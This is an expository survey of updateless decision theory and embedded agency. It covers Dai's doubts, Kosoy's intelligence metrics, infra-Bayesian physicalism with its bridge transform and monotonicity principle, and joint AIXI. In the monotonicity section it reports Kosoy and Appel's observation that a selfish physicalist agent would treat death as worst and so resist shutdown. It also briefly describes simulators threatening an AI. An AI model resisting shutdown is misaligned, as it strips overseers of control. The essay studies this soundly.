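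In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz asks why the agent has to be certain which decision theory it follows, and why it holds this fixed in everything it supposes. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes action A in this situation. Some agents do take A, so this is an ordinary possibility, whereas a mathematical function can't return something it doesn't. Like Taylor's proposal to let the source code vary, this avoids supposing an impossible world.

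Schwarz's supposition suits agents that don't know their own code, including every human. A reader of *Embedded Agency* asked how an embedded agent could know its code perfectly, or even be sure that it is a computing device. Dai raised the same problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). UDT gives the agent its code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes its correlation with another agent a well-defined mathematical question. Dai didn't know how humans, who don't have these strings, should reason about such correlations.

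One reader replied that people do it all the time. They urge each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did, and not to litter because the streets would fill with rubbish if everyone did. Someone who knows a little about how she and other people came to think as they do can assign some probability to a connection between her choices and theirs. In Newcomb's problem, a chance of slightly more than 0.1% that the predictor's model of her always chooses as she does would be enough reason to take only one box.

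But this person, unlike Dai's agent, doesn't know her own code. She can't simply ask what follows if S returns 1, without referring to herself, and has to ask what follows if "whatever program I am" returns 1. To apply this to a world-program, she needs to know which part of that world is her, and she has only her memories and sensations to go by. She therefore needs a bridge hypothesis after all. The exemption Oesterheld grants to logical theories seems to depend on the agent knowing its own code.

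Kosoy suggested several possible solutions. People may have something like unconscious access to their code, through an intuition about which minds count as "me". A version of her theory might let the agent be uncertain about its code. Or humans may be better described as Cartesian agents, which don't need to know their code and, in her framework, still follow UDT's advice in some Newcomb-like problems.

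### A prior over all of mathematics

Once an agent knows what to look for, it needs a list of worlds to search and a weight for each. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai suggests starting with the longest possible list, the "Level IV multiverse" proposed by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. The agent would then have preferences over all of mathematics, perhaps expressed as a utility function over statements in set theory. It would try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

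Dai argues that this should be the default because nobody can rule out that Tegmark is right, and because an agent might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. In a later discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he pointed out that he had stated his metaphysical assumptions explicitly in his first post.

Assuming that every world exists changes what a prior means. AIXI's weights are degrees of belief about which environment is real, and evidence usually overwhelms them eventually. If every world exists, a weight can only measure how much the agent cares about that world, and no evidence will alter it. In counterfactual mugging, with $100 at stake against $10,000, the agent pays if tails has more than a hundredth of the weight of heads. Two agents with starting weights just either side of that threshold will therefore act differently,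 whatever they later observe.

In a 2025 exchange, Dai argued that simplicity favours the multiverse. A very short program can run all programs by taking turns, running one step of the first, then a step each of the first two, and so on, so the whole collection is simpler than most of its members. A doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, the field behind AIXI's prior, thought this was circular, because Dai measured simplicity by what is easy to run on a universal computer and then concluded that the world is such a computer. He added that the saving disappears once one has to specify which universe is ours. For example, a 100-bit program might run every universe, but picking out one whose own program has 1,000 bits would take about another 1,000 bits.

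Suppose a 100-bit program runs every universe and a 1,000-bit program runs only one. AIXI has to predict its own inputs, so it needs extra bits to locate them among all the universes, and these cancel the saving from the shorter program. UDT doesn't need the extra bits, because its world-programs contain no pointer to the agent. The simplicity rule would then give the 100-bit program 2^900 times the weight of the 1,000-bit one. But because the shorter program contains every universe, the utility function has to settle how much each one matters, which turns the problem of choosing a prior into a problem about values.

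The student put the chance that we live in something like this multiverse at about a third, and suspected that a superintelligence would see a reason to dismiss the idea. He also expected agents that care about all of mathematics to lose out to agents that care only about our universe. Dai answered that no observation could make the weight of such hypotheses negligible, so an agent has to take them into account.

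In UDT, how an agent reasons about the number of its copies also depends on its values. Suppose a coin toss produces one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails, and someone offers every copy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If the agent cares about the total its copies receive, buying loses 60 cents on heads and gains 80 on tails, so it buys. If it cares about the average per copy, buying loses 60 cents on heads and gains only 40 on tails, so it refuses. UDT gives tails a probability of one half in both cases and lets the agent's preferences determine whether it buys, whereas other theories treat this as a dispute about the probability of tails. In 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT's approach was right. He asked where the preferences were supposed to come from, and remarked that "we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems".

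### From dry boxes to particles

Even someone with clear preferences would have to express them in terms of world-programs. Dai named this faithful translation as the second major open problem for his theory, after logical uncertainty. Suppose the owner of a warehouse wants a robot to keep her boxes dry. A world-program written at the level of everyday objects could record each box as wet or dry and call S whenever the robot has to move. The utility function would only have to count the dry boxes. A program for the underlying physics would contain particles and laws, with no boxes and no line that calls S. The agent would have to find the effects of its decisions by reasoning, and the utility function would have to specify which arrangements of particles count as a dry box. (Does cardboard that has absorbed a little moisture from the air count?)

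The everyday program is easier to use, but it has no rule for what happens when a box rots. The physical program does better, but it too would be incomplete if physicists discovered a deeper level. If both programs are on the agent's list, Dai's formula treats them as two separate worlds, so it counts the warehouse twice.

One commenter on MacAskill's critique noted that a physical theory often consists of a mathematical system and an interpretation, which specifies what larger things the system represents and how people observe it. A world-program supplies only the mathematical system, so the utility function has to supply the interpretation. AIXI avoids this work because its reward arrives as a number. A reader of *Embedded Agency* pointed out that a Cartesian agent can face the same problem. If it cared about boxes and discovered that the world consists of something else, it would also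 have to revise its goals.

Changing tastes are easier to handle. MacAskill describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, tries both kinds, and finds she prefers hummus. He argues that an agent judging by its prior would still choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy under that prior is to choose whichever she turns out to like, because what she has learned about her tastes is part of the policy's input.

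### Values that refer to oneself

UDT's utility function assigns a value to the history of a whole world. Dai contrasts this with a centred history, which also has a pointer to the individual who is "me". Selfish preferences seem to need this pointer. If someone copies a selfish person and lets copy 1 choose between keeping $10 and giving copy 2 $20, copy 1 keeps the $10. A UDT agent that values the total its copies receive gives the $20. Its designer could make the utility function count only copy 1's money, but then copy 2 would also try to get money for copy 1.

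In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai considered how to build an agent with selfish values. A designer could write a detailed description of the agent into its utility function, but humans aren't born with such descriptions. Alternatively, the agent could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. In counterfactual mugging, this agent sees heads, stops caring about the version of itself that sees tails, and refuses to pay. Before the toss, it would have wanted to pay if the coin landed heads, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Selfish values of this kind are therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning an agent with them would choose to change them.

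MacAskill's best-known counterexample to FDT shows why this matters for people. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and taking the right one costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note saying that she did expect that. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. FDT tells you to take the left box, which is a good bet under the prior unless avoiding such a death is worth more than $10^26 to you. MacAskill finds this advice absurd because you can see the bomb.

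Dai noted that the answer depends on what the simulated person sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, UDT can take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, so you survive. If the simulation does see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. A selfish person might then take the right box, reasoning that the left box will kill her if she is real and that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. UDT can't reason like this, because it gives equal weight to the interests of the simulation and the real person.

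One commenter replied that even a selfish person would have committed to the left box before opening her eyes, so her only mistake was failing to do so. Dai agreed about the commitment, but she hadn't made one, and he didn't know what to tell her unless someone could show that such selfish values are wrong. The commenter then suggested that she adopt UDT from that moment, with a utility function that counts only people who have seen the bomb. Dai found nothing wrong with this, except that she would no longer be selfish in the way she had been. He thought none of this counted against UDT as a theory for artificial agents, since there seemed to be no reason to give them selfish values.

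Kosoy sees less difficulty, even for humans. When copies disagree about whose interests matter, she compares them to a person who plans today to save money next week and then spends it. In her view, both are failures of rationality that a better reasoner would resolve by negotiating with its other selves. Another contributor proposed that all copies should serve the original, but it isn't always clear which one is the original.

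### Dai's later doubts

Dai recalled in 2023 that UDT had at first looked like a clear advance, because it seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between twins and reasoning about copies. By then he was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track".

One of his puzzles concerns a population of UDT agents that includes a few causal decision theorists. Random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody can tell who is who. Suppose, for example, that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual betrayal gives each player 1, and betraying a cooperator gives the betrayer 5 and the victim 0. If 90% of the population follows UDT, its followers do best to cooperate, which gets them 2.7 points on average, compared with 1 if they all betrayed. The causal decision theorists betray everyone and average 4.6. They therefore don't want to become more like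 UDT agents, which weakens the argument that every agent has a reason to adopt UDT.

Some readers replied that any small group can gain by exploiting a larger one that cooperates. Dai answered that this doesn't hold when the group sizes are reversed. If only 10% of the population followed UDT, cooperating would earn them 0.3, so they would betray too, and everyone would get 1.

Kosoy objected to Dai's pessimism. She thinks the old formal versions of UDT are wrong but the intuition behind it is largely justified, and that later work on learning agents has strengthened the case for that intuition. She summarized Dai's view as being that UDT might have been a wrong turn entirely, and he said this was basically right, though a little stronger than he would put it. In his experience, an idea that looks close to a final answer in philosophy usually turns out to lead to new problems. In the 2025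 exchange, he still didn't want to defend UDT overall, but he called the Level IV multiverse a powerful motivation for UDT "or something like it".

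## Has the idea been made into a complete mathematical theory?

No one has yet made the idea into a complete mathematical theory, though Kosoy has come closest. Since about 2013 she has been trying to replace UDT's early formal versions with a single theory that covers the agent's choices, its prior and its place in the world.

Kosoy began with a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring any agent by the weighted average reward that AIXI maximises. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy objected that nothing in the environment can break or modify such an agent. She proposed instead scoring a program by how well the universe goes if a programmer loads it into a robot. This score is the value of the programmer's decision to install that program, so it depends on a decision theory.

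Neither standard decision theory scores programs sensibly. Evidential decision theory averages the utility of universes in which the robot has the program. If rich civilisations were the only ones that wrote long programs, a long program would score well even if it did nothing. Causal decision theory scores a program as if a miracle had put it into the robot, whatever happened earlier, so it favours programs that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy's first attempt to use UDT instead didn't satisfy her, and in February 2014 she published another.

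### Stopping the analysis in time

Kosoy (2014), in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, starts with a method for logical uncertainty that Benja Fallenstein had already proposed. Toss a fair coin for every statement in a formal system to decide whether to call it true or false. Then throw out every set of results that leads to a contradiction of length $D$ or less:

$$P_D(s):=P_0(s\mid\text{there are no contradictions of length}\le D)$$

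$P_0$ gives every statement $s$ a probability of one half. $D$, which Kosoy calls the depth of analysis, represents the available computing resources.

With just two statements, "the program returns 1" and "the utility is 1", there are four combinations of true and false, which at first are equally likely. If a short proof then shows that the utility is 1 whenever the program returns 1, one combination is ruled out and three remain. The program now has a one-third chance of returning 1, and if it does, the utility is certainly 1. A deeper analysis might prove that the program doesn't return 1. Its chance of returning 1 would then fall to zero, and there would no longer be an answer to what would happen if it did.

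Kosoy therefore stops just before that point. For a decision algorithm $A$, a possible output $c$ and a utility $U$ between 0 and 1, the value of the output is

$$V(c,A;U):=E_{D(c,A)}(U\mid\text{"}A\text{ produces }c\text{"}),$$

where $D(c,A)$ is the greatest depth at which "$A$ produces $c$" still has a probability above zero. (If no depth rules the output out, its value is the limit as the depth grows.)

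A reader suspected that this was meant to keep out spurious proofs, and asked whether it would cause new problems. Kosoy answered that it gives the right values in simple examples, because a short proof links each output to its utility and no short proof shows which output the program returns. The method is weaker when it is easier to predict which output the program returns than to predict the consequences of its outputs. The analysis then stops before establishing anything about the utility of a rejected output. Each binary digit of that utility still has a probability of one half, so an output that would have led to 0.1 gets a value of 0.5 and ranks above one correctly valued at 0.4.

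### A prior that trusts the hardware

An agent also needs some idea of what it is running on. Kosoy gives it an innate model, which might describe a computer with sensory registers whose contents can change in any way at all. The agent's hypotheses are programs that print the history of a universe, and she weights each hypothesis $H$ by

$$QS(H):=2^{-L(H)}\left(1-e^{-t(H)/t}\right).$$

$L(H)$ is the program's length in bits, so the first factor is the usual preference for simplicity. $t(H)$ is how long the hypothesis obeys the innate model, and $t$ is roughly how long the programmer expects the model to hold. If $t$ is 1,000 steps, a hypothesis that always obeys the model keeps its full weight, one that breaks it after 1,000 steps keeps 63%, and one that breaks it after 10 steps keeps 1%.

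The intelligence of a program $Q_0$ is then

$$I(Q_0):=E_{QS}\left(E_{\max}\left(U(Y(H))\mid\text{"}Q(Y(H))=Q_0\text{"}\right)\right).$$

$Y(H)$ is the history the hypothesis prints, and $Q$ extracts the program loaded into the robot at the start. For each hypothesis, one supposes that this program is $Q_0$ and calculates the expected utility at the greatest depth the supposition allows. The outer expectation averages the results with the weights above.

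Because the metric scores whole programs, it accounts for the time and side effects of thinking. It also treats the robot's computer as part of the universe, so an anvil can hit it.

But the metric still has what Kosoy calls a weak anvil problem. The utility function describes the world in the innate model's terms. If that model can't represent a destroyed computer, every history must keep listing the contents of the computer's registers after the anvil has fallen. Unlike AIXI, the agent can discover that the anvil violates the model, but it has no definite expectation about what happens next. Kosoy suggests that it might expect the machine's "ghost" to behave more or less at random. A utility function written for a working computer would then keep scoring the ghost, with unintended results. She proposes including the possibility of destruction in the innate model from the start.

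The same dependence on the model causes a problem in one kind of counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega tosses a coin and, on tails, rewards the agent's favourite cause in a universe where nobody built the agent. The simpler innate models assume that the agent exists, so the metric can't include the benefit. Kosoy acknowledged that the prior was already "partially updated" in favour of the agent's existence.

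### The ideal universe and the physical one

Two weeks later Kosoy replaced this metric, partly because of what happens when the innate model is slightly wrong. Suppose the model describes a human brain down to its fundamental particles, and the agent discovers that it is a simulation that only goes down to molecules. Every hypothesis that fits the discovery contradicts the model almost at once, and so has almost no weight. The agent trusted its own mind because it was confident in the model, and it has now lost that confidence.

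The revision of March 2014 uses two universes:

$$I_U(q):=E_T\big[E_D[E_L[U(Y(D))\mid Q(X(T))=q]]\mid N\big]$$

$X$ is an ideal universe, in which the agent's computer works exactly as the innate model $N$ specifies and nothing can damage it. $Y$ is the physical universe, in which anything can happen to the computer. $T$ is a random program that generates the ideal universe, restricted to programs consistent with $N$. $D$, which no longer means depth, is a random program that generates the physical universe, drawn from the simplicity prior without restriction. The agent's program $q$ is in the ideal universe, but $U$ measures utility only in the physical one.

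The only link between the two universes is $E_L$, an expectation under logical uncertainty. For each binary digit of the utility, Kosoy compares the chance that a random string of bits encodes a proof that "the ideal agent has program $q$" implies the digit is 1 with the chance that the string encodes a proof that the digit is 0 under the same assumption. A proof ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely, so shorter proofs count for more. This again assumes that real consequences have shorter proofs than spurious ones, which isn't always so. If a robot in the physical universe gets its program from much the same process as the ideal agent does, a fairly short proof can connect the two programs.

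This arrangement deals with some of the damage that UDT1.1 handles badly. Having a second computer check the answers wastes time in the ideal universe, but only the physical universe counts towards the score, and processors do fail there. A program that asks for the check can therefore score higher than one that doesn't.

The drawback, as Kosoy herself said, is that the ideal universe still contains a Cartesian agent. It has a fixed machine with fixed sensory registers, and no physical event can affect it. She called the result the intelligence of a physicalist agent, but it is only partly physicalist. The robots and everything the agent cares about are physical, while the agent whose program receives the score is an abstract object that the robots imitate more or less well. No physical event could affect Dai's S either, so Kosoy had made an assumption of UDT explicit rather than removing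 it.

Once the physical universe was no longer tied to the innate model, the utility function also had no fixed set of terms to be defined in, since it had to score every possible sequence of numbers. For an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life (small patterns that travel across the grid), Kosoy suggested decoding every universe as a grid of cells. The agent would count gliders among the cells that obey the game's rules and give the other cells some fixed value, such as zero.

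### Why start again with physics?

Seven years later, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published a different theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). They want hypotheses to describe the world as physicists do, without referring to any agent's inputs. They argue that a prior over programs that print observations favours the observer in absurd ways.

Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. A program that prints pixels needs only a short addition to include the rule "when all my pixels are black, the laws of physics change." If the addition takes 20 bits, AIXI gives the hypothesis with this rule about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one, which is far too much. In a program that describes particles, the same rule would have to specify the camera, which would make it enormously longer.

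Bridge rules, which link physics to an AI's inputs, create a second problem. In Daniel Filan's 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes intelligent beings in another universe who simulate an AI from ours and write its simulated inputs somewhere that is easy to specify in their own physics. If this shortens the bridge rule by 100 bits, the AI will think it 2^100 times as likely that it is in the simulation. The simulators can then threaten it with something terrible to make it do what they want.

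Such an agent can't list all possible physical worlds and give each a probability, because it is smaller than the world and its list will never include a complete and correct description of it. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of worst-case planning that also contributed to UDT1.01, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty with no single probability attached. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is between 30% and 60%. A bet pays 100 on heads, and the alternative is a guaranteed 40. An agent that averaged the range would value the bet at 45 and take it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at 30, its lowest expected payoff, and takes the 40.

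It has an advantage when the agent understands only part of the world. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits don't fit any hypothesis the agent has. A Bayesian who treats the odd-numbered bits as fair coin tosses, when they aren't, may fail to learn the pattern in the even-numbered ones. If the agent's set allows any values for the odd-numbered bits, they can't mislead it.

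### Which programs is a universe running?

A hypothesis in the new theory is a joint belief about computations (what each program outputs) and physics (how the universe behaves). Kosoy and Appel define a bridge transform, which uses such a belief to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different.

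The smallest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a physical world that consists of one lamp. The transform adds a third item to each possibility: the set $\alpha$ of outputs that the state of the physical world leaves open. If $\alpha$ is {0, 1}, the lamp reveals nothing about the output, and the program isn't running. If $\alpha$ is {0}, the program is running and has output 0. A belief $\theta$ about outputs, sets and lamps belongs to the transform of a hypothesis $\Theta$ if the output always lies in $\alpha$ and

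$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta\quad\text{for every }s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.$$

$\Gamma$ is the set of possible outputs and $\Phi$ the set of possible lamps. The expression works from right to left:

1. Replace each output by another, according to any rule $s$, and leave $\alpha$ and the lamp alone.
2. Delete the cases in which the new output isn't in $\alpha$. (The weights may add up to less than 1, so deleting is allowed.)
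3. Drop $\alpha$, and check that the hypothesis permits what is left.

Suppose first that the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0, and that the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the output were 0 and the lamp off without the program running, $\alpha$ would be {0, 1}, so we could replace the 0 with a 1. The output would then be 1 with the lamp off, which contradicts the hypothesis. So $\alpha$ must be {0}, and the program is running.

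Now suppose the lamp is always off. The same replacement gives an output of 1 with the lamp off, which this hypothesis permits, so the program may well not be running.

A faulty lamp comes in between. Suppose it is on 20% of the time if the output is 0 and 90% of the time if the output is 1. In either case it is on at least 20% of the time and off at least 10% of the time, so 30% of its behaviour could be the same whatever the program does. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability that the transform gives to "the program isn't running":

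$$1-d_{TV}(\phi(0),\phi(1))=1-0.7=0.3$$

Here $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the lamp's probabilities for each output, and $d_{TV}$ is half the sum of the differences between them.

The method breaks down with ordinary probabilities. In the example of the lamp that is always off, suppose the agent gives the output a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 1. If $\alpha$ were always {0, 1}, replacing every output with 0 would give a 100% chance of 0, but the hypothesis requires 60%. As long as the probabilities add up to 1, the only belief that passes has $\alpha$ = {0} in 60% of cases and $\alpha$ = {1} in the other 40%. The test therefore counts the program as running, although the lamp has nothing to do with it. The same happens with nearly every program, because the test treats any definite probability for an output as information about that output contained in the world. Kosoy gives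 the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes. The agent can sensibly ask whether a program is running only if it has Knightian uncertainty about that program.

Soares listed a definition of what it means for an environment to contain an algorithm among the things naturalized induction still needed. The bridge transform is a candidate. It also gives the agent a way to find itself. The agent knows its own source code and considers that code with the input "I see a red room". If the physical world would look different depending on whether the code's output was to raise the left hand or the right, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent needs no separate rule linking its experience to the physics. The number of copies makes no difference, because a universe that runs the agent eighty times on one input reveals the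 same output as one that runs it once.

MacAskill's doubt that there is a fact about what a machine computes applies here too. The transform starts from the agent's beliefs, so if the agent is certain of some mathematical fact, then according to the transform, the world contains that fact. Kosoy and Appel reply that when an agent learns a fact, that is a physical event, so the world does contain the fact from then on, and other agents who know this should agree. They think manifest computations may be objective in this sense, but they haven't proved it.

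### Real memories and false ones

The agent chooses a policy in advance, as in UDT1.1, by asking what would happen if its code implemented each possible policy. But Kosoy and Appel reject the plain UDT version of this question, in which the agent supposes that its code follows the policy on every input. Their objection is that somebody might run the code with invented memories. An agent that had to take such copies into account could never rely on its own memory, so it could never learn anything.

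In their version, the policy applies to the agent only where its memories are real. A history counts as real if the universe has also run the agent on every earlier part of it, the actions in it are the ones the agent would take, and the agent's external computer has given correct answers. A robot that wakes after a night switched off still has real memories, because its record continues from where it stopped. If someone simulates the robot with a memory of pressing a button that it would never press, the policy doesn't apply, and the robot treats the simulation as part of its surroundings. The history in Omega's simulation in counterfactual mugging can count as real, because only its latest observation, the coin, has to be false.

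The expected loss of a policy $\pi$ is

$$L_{pol}(\pi,\zeta):=\left(\mathrm{Br}(\zeta\ltimes\Theta)\cap\top_{C^{\pi}_{fair}}\right)(L).$$

$\zeta$ is the prior over hypotheses, and $L$ is a loss, or negative utility. The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, combines the results, and keeps only the possibilities in which its code follows $\pi$ on real memories. It then finds the worst expected loss among them and picks the policy that minimizes it.

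Kosoy and Appel use this to define a new measure of intelligence, based on how rarely a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own. If one in 1,024 random policies does, the agent scores 10 bits. They also check the theory against the older one, and find that each policy's physicalist loss equals its ordinary loss in a world that has a Cartesian boundary and never runs the agent on a history that doesn't occur.

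The definition of real memories is tentative, and the theory still fixes the agent's possible actions and observations in advance. In that respect it goes back to input-output maps, which Kosoy's 2014 metrics avoided.

### Why more computation can never be worse

$L$ depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, not on what the universe consists of. An agent that wants paperclips must therefore specify which computations amount to a world with paperclips, and a simulated paperclip then counts as much as a steel one. An agent with this kind of loss function can easily care about things it doesn't observe, but it is almost impossible for it to dislike them.

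The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal some process, too small to have been noticed, that runs the program. Since the agent plans for the worst case, an agent that doesn't want a program to run has to assume that it is running, whatever the agent does. So the agent's loss can't usefully go up when more programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

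Kosoy's illustration is a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. Suppose it likes green and hates red, and would like to assign the losses in the middle column (the numbers are invented):

| Experiences the universe runs | Intended loss | Loss the theory uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 8 |
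| Both | 8 | 8 |

The theory replaces each number with the largest loss in any row where at least the same experiences are running. The agent then has no reason to prefer non-existence to the red room, or to stop someone from adding the red room to the green one. More generally, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a disconnected world can never do harm. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this is a reason to expect such an agent to resist being shut down.

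Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses in 2021, starting with the one they found most plausible:

1. Humans aren't perfect physicalists, and a different theory is needed for partly Cartesian agents in a physical universe.
2. The mathematics is wrong somewhere.
3. Nobody can be certain what follows death, so an apparent preference for death is really a belief that something better may follow.
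4. The principle is correct, odd as it sounds.

The third response can reproduce people's choices, but it misdescribes their reasons. Suppose the worst possible loss is 10, and someone prefers death to a life with a loss of 9. The theory can explain this by assigning her a 20% belief in an afterlife with a loss of 4, since 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8. But she may not believe in an afterlife at all. Accepting the first response means accepting that the theory doesn't describe people, which matters because Kosoy hopes to use it for AI systems that learn what people want. She and Appel argued that this might do little damage, because such a system would go wrong mainly when choosing between destruction and something worse. A year later Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange.

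### A repair, and what is still missing

The second response has been the most productive. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a new transform, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the monotonicity principle. The original transform accepts every belief that passes its test, including beliefs in which far more programs are running than the evidence requires. The new one starts from the beliefs in which as little as possible is running and adds only what it needs to remain consistent. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program isn't running, and can want it not to run. Ogren's example is the calculation 7 × 9, which a universe doesn't run if nothing in it depends on the answer. In such a universe, nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

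The new transform can rule out possibilities without evidence. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs, and the agent has no information about how the program relates to the world. Under the original transform, the program may or may not be running. Under the new one, it definitely isn't. If the agent then learns the output, the new transform implies that the program is running, which it had just ruled out. More information should narrow the possibilities, but here it adds one. Kosoy and Appel considered nearly the same repair in 2021 and set it aside for this reason, expecting it to interfere with learning.

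Nobody can yet tell how much it interferes, because the theory has no account of learning, which Ogren calls its biggest hole. It lacks a regret bound, a guarantee on how much an agent loses by not knowing from the start which hypothesis is true. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that a simple bound might apply when a free experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, and would guarantee that the agent does about as well as if it had known all along. She and Appel hadn't proved even that, and three years later Ogren still listed both the proof and a suitable definition of regret as future work. Ogren also notes that the formal guarantees will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, so they won't cover an agent whose hardware alters what it remembers, even though the agent can regard that hardware as an ordinary part of the universe.

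Other parts are unfinished too. The 2021 definitions cover only finite sets and a fixed lifespan, and they leave open which simplicity prior to use over physical hypotheses. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) applies the theory to quantum physics and calls it "still somewhat tentative". Several of the paper's proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, so they would need to be redone for the new transform. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) builds a proposal for aligning AI systems on the theory, which makes the missing guarantees matter more. In April 2025, Kosoy announced a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, which covers learning with sets of probabilities in general. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page listed that paper in May 2026 alongside the work on quantum mechanics.

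Kosoy has also sketched what learning might mean for a physicalist agent. She doesn't expect it to be able to learn the truth about the physical universe in general, because some experiments are fatal. It could learn mathematics instead, given enough computing power, and use the results to plan under its prior. She assumes that calculating has no side effects, which excludes cases like Soares's box of prizes.

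## Does putting the agent inside its world-model depend on not updating?

UDT combines two ideas that can exist separately. The agent compares outputs by their logical consequences, and it does so without conditioning its prior on what it has observed. Dai proposed the two together, but an agent does not have to give up updating to be in its own world-model. Several theories put an updating agent into the worlds it considers, and Jessica Taylor has described an updateless agent that stays outside them.

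### Actions as evidence

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the agent a model of both itself and its surroundings. The environment has a hidden state, which may include facts about the agent that the agent doesn't know. This state influences both what the agent observes and what it does, so the agent has a probability for each of its own future actions and can treat an action as evidence about the hidden state.

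Their example is a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the population is infected, and that infected people stroke a kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20%. Stroking the kitten adds 1 to utility and being ill subtracts 10. An evidential agent reasons that it is 80% likely to be infected if it strokes the kitten, for an expected utility of −7, and 20% likely if it refuses, for −2, so it refuses. A causal agent puts the chance at 50% either way, which gives −4 for stroking the kitten and −5 for refusing, so it strokes the kitten.

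An evidential agent with several decisions to make also has to settle whether its plans count as evidence. Suppose it can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite before any kitten appears. If it counts its whole future policy as evidence, it notes that it would refuse a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. If it counts only the action it is about to take, it does not yet have this evidence that it is healthy, so it sees the doctor. Causal decision theory has only one version, because an action the agent imagines forcing on itself is not evidence about the hidden state.

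All these agents update, and they can do worse because of it. In one variation on Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the large box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent would take only the large box if they hadn't looked. Once they know what is in it, their choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so they take both. They therefore avoid looking. A UDT agent whose policy is to take only the large box, whatever it sees there, has no reason to avoid looking.

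The model also includes little of the agent. It has to give probabilities for the agent's actions, but it needn't contain the process that produces them, and actions and observations still alternate as they do for AIXI. Everitt and colleagues accept that an environment containing the agent might modify the agent's algorithm, so that the agent doesn't act as it planned. They set this possibility aside by assuming that the agent's model is accurate in every way that matters to the agent.

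### AIXI with its own actions in the prior

An agent that isn't given a model needs a prior over possible models. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to adapt AIXI, which they call joint AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs, while joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole history, including the actions. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's latest action gains weight, so its forecast of the next observation counts for more. This makes joint AIXI an evidential agent.

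None of joint AIXI's hypotheses describes joint AIXI, because its choices are harder to compute than anything they can generate. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about where the actions come from, and let an adversary choose them. In their simple test world, the agent outputs 0 or 1, and its reward is always the number it has just output. But for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero. The original AIXI can't fail this way, because "the reward equals the action" is one of its hypotheses and every reward confirms it.

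Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities, which like AIXI's can add up to less than 1, removes this failure. Once they add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Nobody has proved the same for environments with randomness. Even without rescaling, the result shows only that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, because it is unknown whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce a sequence that defeats it.

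### An oracle for questions about itself

A more thorough but difficult remedy is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies the other might follow. The first agent's best policy depends on its list and may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding it there changes the second agent's beliefs, and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. The lists therefore have to be built so that each already contains the other agent's best policy. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem, because each agent's prior has to give some weight to the truth about the other's policy.

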